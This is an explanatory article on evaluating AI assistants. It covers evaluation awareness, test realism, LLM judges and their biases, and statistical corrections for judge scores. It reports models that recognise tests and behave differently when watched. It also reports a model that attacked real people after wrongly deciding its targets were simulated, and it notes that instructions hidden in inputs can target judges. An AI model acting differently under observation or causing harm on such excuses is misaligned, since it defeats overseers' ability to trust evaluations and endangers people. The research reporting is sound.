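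The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release. In December 2026, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one test, 96 percent of runs had Claude Mythos 5.2 considering whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

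A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on it. A model that wondered about tests in every conversation, including those with real customers, would also reach 96 percent, and its behavior in tests might still be typical. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure closer to the problem. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge linked awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic barely estimated whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much, so a reader can't correct the safety results for it.

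Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior, and adding awareness reduced it. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of the tests (Fortune, 2025).

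Researchers can't rely on discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72 percent) but disclosed its awareness more often (11 percent), so disclosure can fall even as awareness rises.

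#### Making scenarios more realistic

To remove the clues, Petri 2.0 uses a second model to check each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and to request a rewrite if the move seems implausible. Anthropic also added specific names and background to the seed instructions so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced stated awareness by a median of 47.3 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for the checking model alone and 21.7 percent for the revised instructions alone. Anthropic expects unstated awareness to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much.

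Some clues have to stay, because a test of whether a model misuses its authority has to give it authority, even if that is unusual. Making a temptation less obvious can also cause models to miss it. In the revised tests, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some models had not noticed the temptation among the ordinary files. A lower score for bad behavior could mean that the model resisted the temptation or that it never noticed it, so a judge should record which happened.

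The third version of Petri has an add-on called Dish that runs the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it would have in real use. This leaves the auditor with fewer details to invent and so fewer chances to make mistakes. Anthropic described the add-on when it handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

#### Mistaking reality for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

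Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behavior in a test just because the model thought nothing was real. The incident shows why, since a model that excuses harm in simulations may do real harm when it mistakes a real situation for a simulation. Good behavior in a test the model has recognized is much weaker evidence, because the model may be behaving well only for the test.

### When tests become training data

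When a developer reuses test prompts for training, such as the shop's difficult customers, they belong in the training column of the table and are no longer a clean test. This can also happen by accident. Petri's seed instructions are public, so they may end up in a later model's pretraining data.

Training on generated behavior tests can cause problems besides memorized answers. Gupta and colleagues warn that evaluation awareness could get worse if Bloom's scenarios end up in training data. A model trained on thousands of them may learn what a Bloom scenario looks like and recognize new ones.

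Replacement tests are easy to generate, but a new batch from the same generator and instructions may differ from the old one only in its details. If the shop trains its assistant on a customer who returns a kettle after 31 days, a test with a customer who returns a toaster after 32 days is hardly new. The shop would do better to exclude entire kinds of case from training, such as gifts, exchanges and customers who claim that a clerk promised an exception, and test the assistant on those.

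## Language models as judges of other models

The simulated customers leave the shop with hundreds of transcripts for its LLM judge to grade. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the work of such a judge as

ŷ = J(x, C),

where x is the item to assess, C is everything else in the prompt, such as the refund policy, and ŷ is the verdict, which can be a score, a preference or a critique.

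Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. They take little compute, but a text that contradicts the reference can still score well, because "you can return it" and "you can't return it" share nearly all their words. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) compared such metrics with expert ratings of business advice. Five of the six models had ROUGE scores between 0.41 and 0.43, but the experts' average ratings of those five ranged from 3.3 to 4.15 out of 5.

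A mechanical check, such as a program that looks for a refund in the shop's records, is more reliable than a model judge but can't measure whether a refusal was tactful. People can assess both, but slowly. The experts in EuroExec spent more than 4,000 hours grading answers to 413 tasks. It makes sense to use mechanical checks wherever they work and a model judge for the rest, and to have people grade a sample to check the judge.

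### Four ways to ask for a verdict

| Format | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Scoring one answer | "Rate this reply to a customer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Explain briefly, then give the number." |
| Comparing two answers | "Here are a customer's message and two replies, A and B. Which is better? Answer A, B or tie." |
| Grading against a reference | "The correct outcome is no refund, because the deadline has passed. Does the reply reach the same conclusion?" |
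| Grading against a rubric | "For each criterion, answer met, partly met or not met: states the correct deadline; gives the reason; stays polite." |

Scoring one answer at a time takes one call per answer and suits large volumes. It also suits reinforcement learning, which needs a number for each reply. But a single score can miss small differences between answers, and scores may shift when the developer changes the judge model, so averages from before and after the change may not be comparable.

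Comparing two answers is better for detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 3 for 3 versions of an assistant to 190 for 20. A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is good enough to use.

A reference answer suits questions with one correct answer, such as math problems. A rubric suits long answers that have to meet several requirements, and it shows which ones an answer missed. In EuroExec, the person who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer would do. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, scores each answer by the share of available points it earns. To choose a judge, three legal experts graded answers to at least 10 percent of the questions in each area of law, and the model whose scores correlated best with theirs was picked.

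### MT-Bench and agreement with people

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, math and coding. In one question, the model must write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85 percent of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

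When ties count, those figures fall to 66 and 63 percent, compared with 33 percent for random verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70 percent of the time when the two models were closely matched and nearly 100 percent of the time when they were very unequal. A developer comparing two recent versions of the same assistant should expect agreement closer to 70 percent.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer judges on MT-Bench and recommend correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa:

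κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The judges agreed with people on 79 to 85 percent of the comparisons, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, can't account for the whole difference. With three possible verdicts and a chance level of one third, 85 percent agreement would give a κ of 0.78. The rest of the difference probably comes from ties, which their percentages leave out. The 66 percent agreement that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included gives a κ of 0.49.

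A judge that often agrees with human raters can still be wrong, because people can make the same mistakes. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a customer buys 5 books at $20, 3 at $30 and 2 at $45, which costs $280. One assistant answered $295. GPT-4, acting as the judge, also calculated $295 and approved the answer, although it got $280 when it solved the problem by itself. A rater in a hurry might approve $295 too, and the study would count the rater and GPT-4 as agreeing.

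On ten math questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 approved a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6, but it often copied mistakes from the answers it was judging. Having it solve the problem in a separate prompt and then use that solution as the reference worked best, with 3 failures.

When people disagreed with GPT-4's verdict, the researchers showed them its explanation. People found the explanation reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their own verdict in 34 percent. The explanations may have included points that people had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

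### Comparisons with a known answer

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, which tests judges on questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This produced 350 pairs in general knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models or favor its own answer over another model's.

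The judge compares each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it picks a different answer, the pair counts as wrong. Under this rule, a judge that picks at random would score 25 percent, and one that always picks the first answer would score zero. GPT-4o scored 51 percent with a simple prompt and 57 percent when it first wrote its own answer. The best model tested, the reasoning model o3-mini, scored 81 percent.

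Newer judges do much better. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer in about 96 percent of JudgeBench pairs, GPT-5.4 in 81 percent and GPT-4o in 67 percent. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers showed the judges each pair in only one order. They also turned off extended reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4, which might do better in normal use. Small judges still do poorly. In *VERA* (2026), specially trained judges with 8 and 14 billion weights scored 57 and 62 percent when tested on both orders.

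These gains may be due more to newer models finding the questions easier than to better judging. Tan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 64 percent at both. A 2026 model can probably solve most questions that were hard for GPT-4o, and then it only has to check which answer matches its own. When Tan and colleagues built new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, its score as a judge fell to 45 percent. A developer who wants to know how well a judge handles a current model's mistakes should build new pairs from that model's answers.

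*RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of whole conversations about a reference text, one of them clearly worse. Its 21 leading judges spanned nearly 1,200 points on the Elo scale. In chess, which uses the same scale, a player with that lead would win almost every game. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures accuracy separately under eight conditions, including changes in order, style and length.

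A judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. In Norman and colleagues' results, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The shop needs a judge that gets the refund rules right, so it shouldn't choose one solely because it ranks high at matching people's preferences.

### Position, length and rating scales

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, so that the two answers were similar. They then showed each pair to judge models in both orders, with instructions to ignore the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases and favored whichever answer came first in 30 percent. Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75 percent.

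Norman and colleagues measure position bias as |P(A) − 0.5|, where P(A) is the share of verdicts that favor one position when the judge is given every pair in both orders. The bias was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which means Qwen chose one position about 69 percent of the time. Running Qwen 3 8B again would not have revealed this bias, because it gave nearly the same verdicts each time.

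The average can also hide bias, because a judge that favors the first answer on half the questions and the second answer on the other half would score zero. The flip rate, the share of pairs where reversing the order changes the verdict, reveals this bias. The median flip rate was 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13 to 38 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

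The safest remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judgments and produces more ties. Randomizing the order requires no extra judgments and prevents either assistant from benefiting on average, but it makes real differences look smaller. If position alone decides 20 percent of verdicts, an assistant that should win 70 percent of comparisons will win only 66 percent (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50).

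Zheng and colleagues tested length bias by padding 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list and put the new version in front of the original, which made the answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4.

Length bias seems to have become much less of a problem. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is a weaker test than padding, because a longer answer often contains more useful detail, and a judge should sometimes prefer it. They also used only one prompt. The shop can repeat the padding test on its own transcripts by rewording a few dozen replies and judging them again.

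Judges may also use only part of a rating scale. In an experiment reported in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a judge gave 192 of 298 responses a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the shop's judge did this, two replies picked at random would both get a 5 about 41 percent of the time, and the scores couldn't show which was better. Counting how often the judge uses each score will show whether it favors a few of them, but not whether those scores are wrong. Most of the responses in that experiment did meet most of their requirements. Comparing replies in pairs or using a rubric gives finer distinctions, but pairs need more calls and a rubric takes time to write.

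### What a judge needs to see

Suppose a customer asks about returning an unopened kettle, and the assistant replies, "I'm so sorry it wasn't right for you! You have 60 days to return unopened items, so there's no rush." The reply is friendly, clear and specific, but the shop's deadline is 30 days. A judge model given only the conversation can't check this. It may rely on what other shops do, but some shops allow 60 days.

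Kumar and colleagues studied this problem by giving the same judges the same answers with and without the source material. In one case, someone asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it found didn't give enough information. The judge flagged no errors in three runs without the passages, but when given them, it flagged that the first passage gave a price range per square foot.

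Three language models judged 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing gives 0.5) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the choice of model affected accuracy far less than access to the document did.

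A judge without the source can also mark more correct statements as errors. On news summaries, a judge flagged 80 percent of the correct sentences as errors without the article and 31 percent with it. A judge without the source could therefore penalize the shop's assistant for giving the right deadline.

#### References and excerpts

Many developers have a model answer on file and might use it in place of the source. On the news summaries, this didn't work:

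| What the judge saw with each summary | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.565 |
| A good reference summary | 0.552 |
| The article | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 |

The likely reason is that there are many good ways to summarize an article. If a correct sentence covers something the reference leaves out, the judge treats it as unsupported, even when the judge also has the article that supports it. The reference helped on questions with a single correct answer, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 with neither the source nor the reference to 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference alone. The shop can give its judge the correct outcome of each case, but a full reference reply might cause the judge to mark down good replies that are worded differently.

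The judge can work from excerpts of a long source. When Kumar and colleagues showed it only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the source, it found 98 percent as many errors as with the full text, with slightly more false alarms. Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms by 14 percent. The shop's policy is short enough to include in full, which is safer because an excerpt could omit an exception elsewhere in the policy. The judge also needs the order record, because it can't apply a 30-day limit without the purchase date.

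The shop should read a judge's reasons to find out whether the judge uses this material. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) points out that a judge can easily flag a document for the wrong reason, and scores judges on the reasons they give. A judge could mark down the 60-day reply for being too cheerful and still miss the mistake.

#### When a model acts on a blind judge's feedback

Kumar and colleagues also had models revise their answers using a judge's comments, while a program checked whether each answer met its instructions. The original answers met 84 percent of the requirements. The revised answers met 70 percent when the judge saw only the answers, and 88 percent when it also saw the instructions. When the models were told to revise without any comments, their answers met 87 percent.

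Most developers would at least show the judge the user's request. In a separate test on 300 answers, the judge saw the request but not the requirements on format, length and wording, as if those were in a hidden system prompt. Its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points. The shop would have the same problem if it showed the judge the customer's message but not the policy.

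The researchers' theory predicted the size of these effects poorly, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds set in advance. But the harm from blind feedback appeared again with a judge from another developer and in repeated runs.

### Judges that run checks

Sometimes the developer doesn't know in advance what evidence a judge will need. For example, an assistant may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the shop's records contain none, and the transcript alone won't show this. You et al. use "agent-as-a-judge" for a judge that gathers evidence or verifies particular points before it decides. Some of these judges follow a fixed list of checks, such as looking up the order, while others use the result of each check to choose the next one or give a verdict. Having several models grade the same transcript and vote doesn't count, because it adds no new evidence.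 The tools these judges use most often are for running code and searching for information.

The benefits of agentic judges have been uneven so far. You et al. compared small agentic judges with ordinary reasoning judges of about the same size. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors despite differences in style, TIR-Judge, which can run code, scored 83.7 percent, and the best ordinary judge scored 73.9. On JudgeBench, TIR-Judge scored 66.7 percent and the best ordinary judge 67.7, while the other agentic judges scored between 45 and 52. The judges were built on different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tools. These benchmarks also use fixed pairs of answers, which rarely require a judge to find missing evidence.

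Every check takes time and money, and a bad search result can make a wrong verdict look well supported. A web page or customer message might also contain instructions aimed at the judge. The shop should let its judge read the order records but not change them. Otherwise, a judge checking whether a refund went through might issue one.

### A judge compared with experts

EuroExec tests a model judge on work where even experts disagree. Forty-seven professionals wrote its 413 tasks from cases they had handled, such as decisions that require consulting a German works council. Six leading models answered the tasks, and two experts graded each answer. The experts scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including reasoning and knowledge of local rules, marked it against the task writer's checklist, and ranked it against the other models' answers. Arnal and colleagues then had DeepSeek V4-Pro grade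 the answers in the same way.

The judge agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. For rankings based on the five qualities, Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.48 between the judge and an expert, and 0.35 between two experts. The judge's average scores also put the six models in the same order as the experts' did. But the scores themselves were different:

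| Model | Experts' rating | Judge's rating | Checklist, experts | Checklist, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

Arnal and colleagues conclude that the judge overrates the best models and underrates the worst. This holds for the ratings, but on the checklist the judge was harsher than the experts on every model. They also argue that the judge agrees so closely with the experts because its scores are more extreme. More extreme scores can't explain the agreement, because τ depends only on the order of the scores. The judge may have ranked the models in nearly their usual order on most tasks, which would match the average expert but miss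 tasks where a weaker model did unusually well. Only one judge was tested, so the pattern may not hold for others.

The judge would have been good enough for choosing the best of these six models, but less useful for deciding whether a model is ready for use. EuroExec counts a task as solved if the answer averages at least 3 on the five qualities and meets at least 60 percent of its checklist, so a judge that is too harsh on the checklist will fail answers that the experts would pass. A developer can correct for this only by having experts grade some of the same answers.

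## Estimating true quality from a judge's scores

The share of answers a judge accepts usually differs from the share that are correct. Suppose the shop's judge marks each transcript as correct or incorrect, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If the assistant handles 500 of 1,000 requests correctly, the judge accepts 450 of those and 150 of the other 500, so the assistant scores 60 percent when its true accuracy is 50 percent.

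Write θ for the true share of correct answers, q₁ for the judge's sensitivity and q₀ for its specificity. The expected score p is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The first term counts the correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts the wrong ones it accepts. A new version of the assistant that is right 60 percent of the time would score 66 percent. The shop would see a 6-point improvement when the real one is 10 points.

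Rearranging the formula explains the shrinkage:

p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ, where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1.

J is Youden's J, a measure from medical testing. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, such as one that accepts everything. Here J is 0.6, so the gap between two assistants' scores is 60 percent of the real gap in their accuracy. This judge overrates an assistant that is right less than 75 percent of the time and underrates one that is right more often. For example, an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time scores only 84 percent.

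### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the new version, this gives (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.60, which is the true value. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

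The shop doesn't know its judge's error rates, so it needs a calibration set, a set of answers labeled by both people and the judge. Comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. More verdicts from the judge can't replace the human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that when a judge compares pairs of answers, its verdicts alone can't show whether an answer wins because it is better or because the judge is biased toward its presentation.

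The corrected score is uncertain because both the test answers and the calibration set are samples. With n test answers, m₁ correct calibration answers and m₀ incorrect ones, its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

The first term nearly disappears if the judge grades enough answers, which is cheap. The other two shrink only if people label more answers. Because the terms are divided by J², halving J at least doubles the width of the confidence interval.

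Lee and colleagues tested their interval in a simulation with this judge, 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. The corrected 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time. An ordinary interval around the raw score almost never did, except near the few accuracies where the raw score is right.

### How many human labels the correction needs

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge in that example accepts 30 percent of the answers, the same share it would accept if every answer were wrong. The interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. For an assistant that is right half the time, the variance formula gives about 640 labels, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of transcripts.

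The shop's employee could get the same precision without the judge by grading a random sample of about 385 transcripts, so calibrating this judge takes more human work than it saves.

A better split of the labels helps a little. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of ten correct and ten incorrect answers, estimate both error rates, then put more of the remaining labels where they reduce uncertainty most. In the example, the best split would still take about 610 labels.

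Calibration can beat direct grading if the judge is accurate enough. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above 85 percent if the model being graded is right half the time, and about 93 percent if it is right 90 percent of the time. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

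Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, made the same comparison with eight models judging one another's answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, calibrating the judge took fewer labels than direct grading for only 6 of 56 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which has questions about images, it never took fewer. Even these figures overstate the benefit of using a judge, because they assume that its verdicts cost nothing and that the labels are split in the best possible way between correct and incorrect answers. Finding enough incorrect answers takes extra work, since nobody knows which ones are incorrect until someone has graded them.

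An accurate judge doesn't always reduce the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84 percent of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but calibrating it would take about four times as many labels as grading GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81 percent of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right 81 percent of the time and have a J of zero. Calibration helped most when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where it reduced the number of labels by about 31 percent.

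### Reusing a calibration on another model

In principle, the shop can do the calibration once and use it for every later version of its assistant, even if later versions are much better. The correction requires only that the judge accept the same share of each version's correct answers, and the same share of each version's incorrect ones.

The judge in EuroExec, the benchmark of business tasks, probably didn't meet this condition. On the checklists, the judge's scores for the best and worst models were 34 points apart, while the experts' scores were 24 points apart. If the experts were right, the judge's error rates must have varied between models, because a judge with fixed error rates can only shrink the differences between models.

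Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they vary. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered MMLU-Pro questions, and Mistral Large judged their reasoning without seeing the final answer letter. Gemma was the better model in biology:

| Biology | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | |
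| Judge's raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, calibrated on Qwen only | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, calibrated on each model | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

(The estimates are medians over many resamples, so the differences don't always match exactly.)

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the correction with a shared calibration made the error much larger. The judge accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's. With Qwen's sensitivity of 0.988 and specificity of 0.395, Gemma's corrected score is

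(0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / (0.395 + 0.988 − 1) ≈ 0.245.

The formula attributes Gemma's low score to wrong answers, when much of it came from correct answers that the judge rejected. Fiedler shows that using model B's calibration for model A shifts A's estimate by about

[θΔq₁ − (1 − θ)Δq₀] / J,

where θ is A's true accuracy, Δq₁ and Δq₀ are A's sensitivity and specificity minus B's, and J is B's. In biology this comes to −46 points, most of the 52-point error. The small J does much of the damage. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers, so dividing by it multiplied every mismatch by 2.6.

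Calibrating on each model separately avoided confidently ranking the wrong model higher, but J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, which made the interval too wide to be useful. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked the wrong model higher, both before and after the shared correction.

Some of the judge's "errors" may have been reasonable. It was told to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the ground truth recorded only whether the final letter was right, and a model can pick the right letter after poor reasoning. If Gemma did this more often than Qwen, the judge and the answer key were partly measuring different things.

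Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, as it did in biology, the developer shouldn't share a calibration between the models. But an interval that includes zero doesn't make sharing safe. In math, the interval included zero and Gemma was 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Checking J for a new model also requires human labels for that model's answers, which reduces the labeling that sharing saves.

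Raw scores can also give the right difference by luck. In law, Mistral Large put the two models at 72 and 70 percent, when their true accuracies were 33 and 31 percent. The errors almost canceled out, so a developer who looked only at the difference would think the judge worked well.

### Prediction-powered inference

The methods so far use human labels either to grade the assistant directly or to measure the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels for both. It starts with the human average and uses the judge to adjust for a lucky or unlucky sample:

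estimate = ȳ + λ(p_all − p_labeled).

Here ȳ is the share of labeled answers that people marked correct, p_labeled is the share of those answers that the judge accepted, and p_all is the share of all answers that the judge accepted. The weight λ determines how much the judge's scores affect the estimate.

Suppose the employee grades 200 of the shop's transcripts and marks 63 percent correct. The judge accepts 68 percent of those 200 but only 66 percent of all transcripts, so the employee's batch was probably slightly better than average. With λ = 1, the estimate is 63 + (66 − 68) = 61 percent.

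A later version of the method, PPI++, chooses λ to minimize the variance. When the judge has graded far more answers than people have, the best value is about

λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)].

For the shop's judge that is 0.64, which makes the estimate 61.7 percent. When J is close to zero, so is λ, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction instead divides by J, so it becomes very unstable when J is small. For an assistant that is right half the time, an interval 10 points wide takes about 240 labels with PPI++, compared with 385 for direct grading and 640 for the Rogan-Gladen correction.

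In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, using no more labels in total than the shared calibration. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that did not include the true lead of 4.8. Its intervals for math, law and engineering all contained the true difference.

Each method assumes that something is the same in the labeled answers and in the answers being assessed:

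| Estimate | What has to be the same |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The share of correct answers |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | The average difference between the judge's labels and people's |

If people label a random sample of the answers being assessed, all three assumptions hold, apart from sampling error. When a developer reuses old labels, some of the assumptions can hold while others fail. Suppose the shop's judge keeps the same error rates, and the labels come from an old assistant that was right half the time and that the judge overrated by 10 points. A new assistant that is right 90 percent of the time scores 84. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 subtracts the old 10 points and gives 74, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the true figure of 90.

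So the Rogan-Gladen correction can handle a change in the assistant's accuracy, but not a change in the judge's error rates. Combining it with prediction-powered inference doesn't help. Fiedler proves that if prediction-powered inference reuses another model's labels, the only value of λ that removes the bias is 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction. The shop should label some transcripts from each new version and use PPI++.

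### A limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any method of this kind could save. The answer depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited verdicts, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. They proved that no unbiased method can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best λ. Then they proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50 percent but no higher than the assessed model's accuracy. In that case a judge can at most halve the number of human labels.

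For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge labels 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. The judge makes 100 mistakes, as many as the model does. The most useful judge with this accuracy would reject all 100 wrong answers and also 100 correct ones. Then ρ² would be 0.44, and each human label would be worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge's mistakes were evenly divided between correct and wrong answers, each human label would be worth only 1.25.

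A correct average from the judge isn't enough, either. Dorner and colleagues construct cases in which the judge accepts exactly the right share of answers but its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are correct. The developer can't know that the average is right without checking it, and checking takes as many labels as measuring the model directly.

The theorem has conditions, and some of them are easy to escape:

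- **The judge is no more accurate than the model.** A developer with a leading model often has no better judge, but one testing a small, cheap model does. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the limit becomes 2/ε. A judge with a fifth as many mistakes could in principle make each label worth ten. The same applies to tasks where checking is much easier than answering.
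- **Labels and verdicts are yes or no.** A judge that gives probabilities provides more information. For these judges, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- **The estimate is unbiased.** Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, allow some bias by restricting the judge's error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods that, like it, treated all answers as one group, and helped most when labels were scarce.
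- **People label a simple random sample.** A developer can instead use the judge's scores to choose what people label.

Real savings were often well below the limit. On MMLU, using a judge cut the number of labels needed by less than half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 judging the MT-Bench answers, the saving was always less than half. The models in both tests are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on how old the models are. A better judge helps only if the models it assesses haven't improved as much.

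In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted answers into ten groups by the judge's score, sampled the same share of each group for people to label, and averaged the labels, weighting each group by its size. The judge affects which answers people label but not the labels themselves, so its biases can't bias the estimate. The best further correction based on the judge's scores reduced the mean squared error by only 1 to 5.3 percent, because sorting had already captured most of their useful information.

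Liu and colleagues also found that a more precise estimate for each system didn't always make it easier to pick the best one. Errors that two systems share cancel out in a comparison, so a method that reduces each system's error can still make the difference between them less certain. To compare two versions of its assistant, the shop should give both the same customer requests and have people grade both replies to each.

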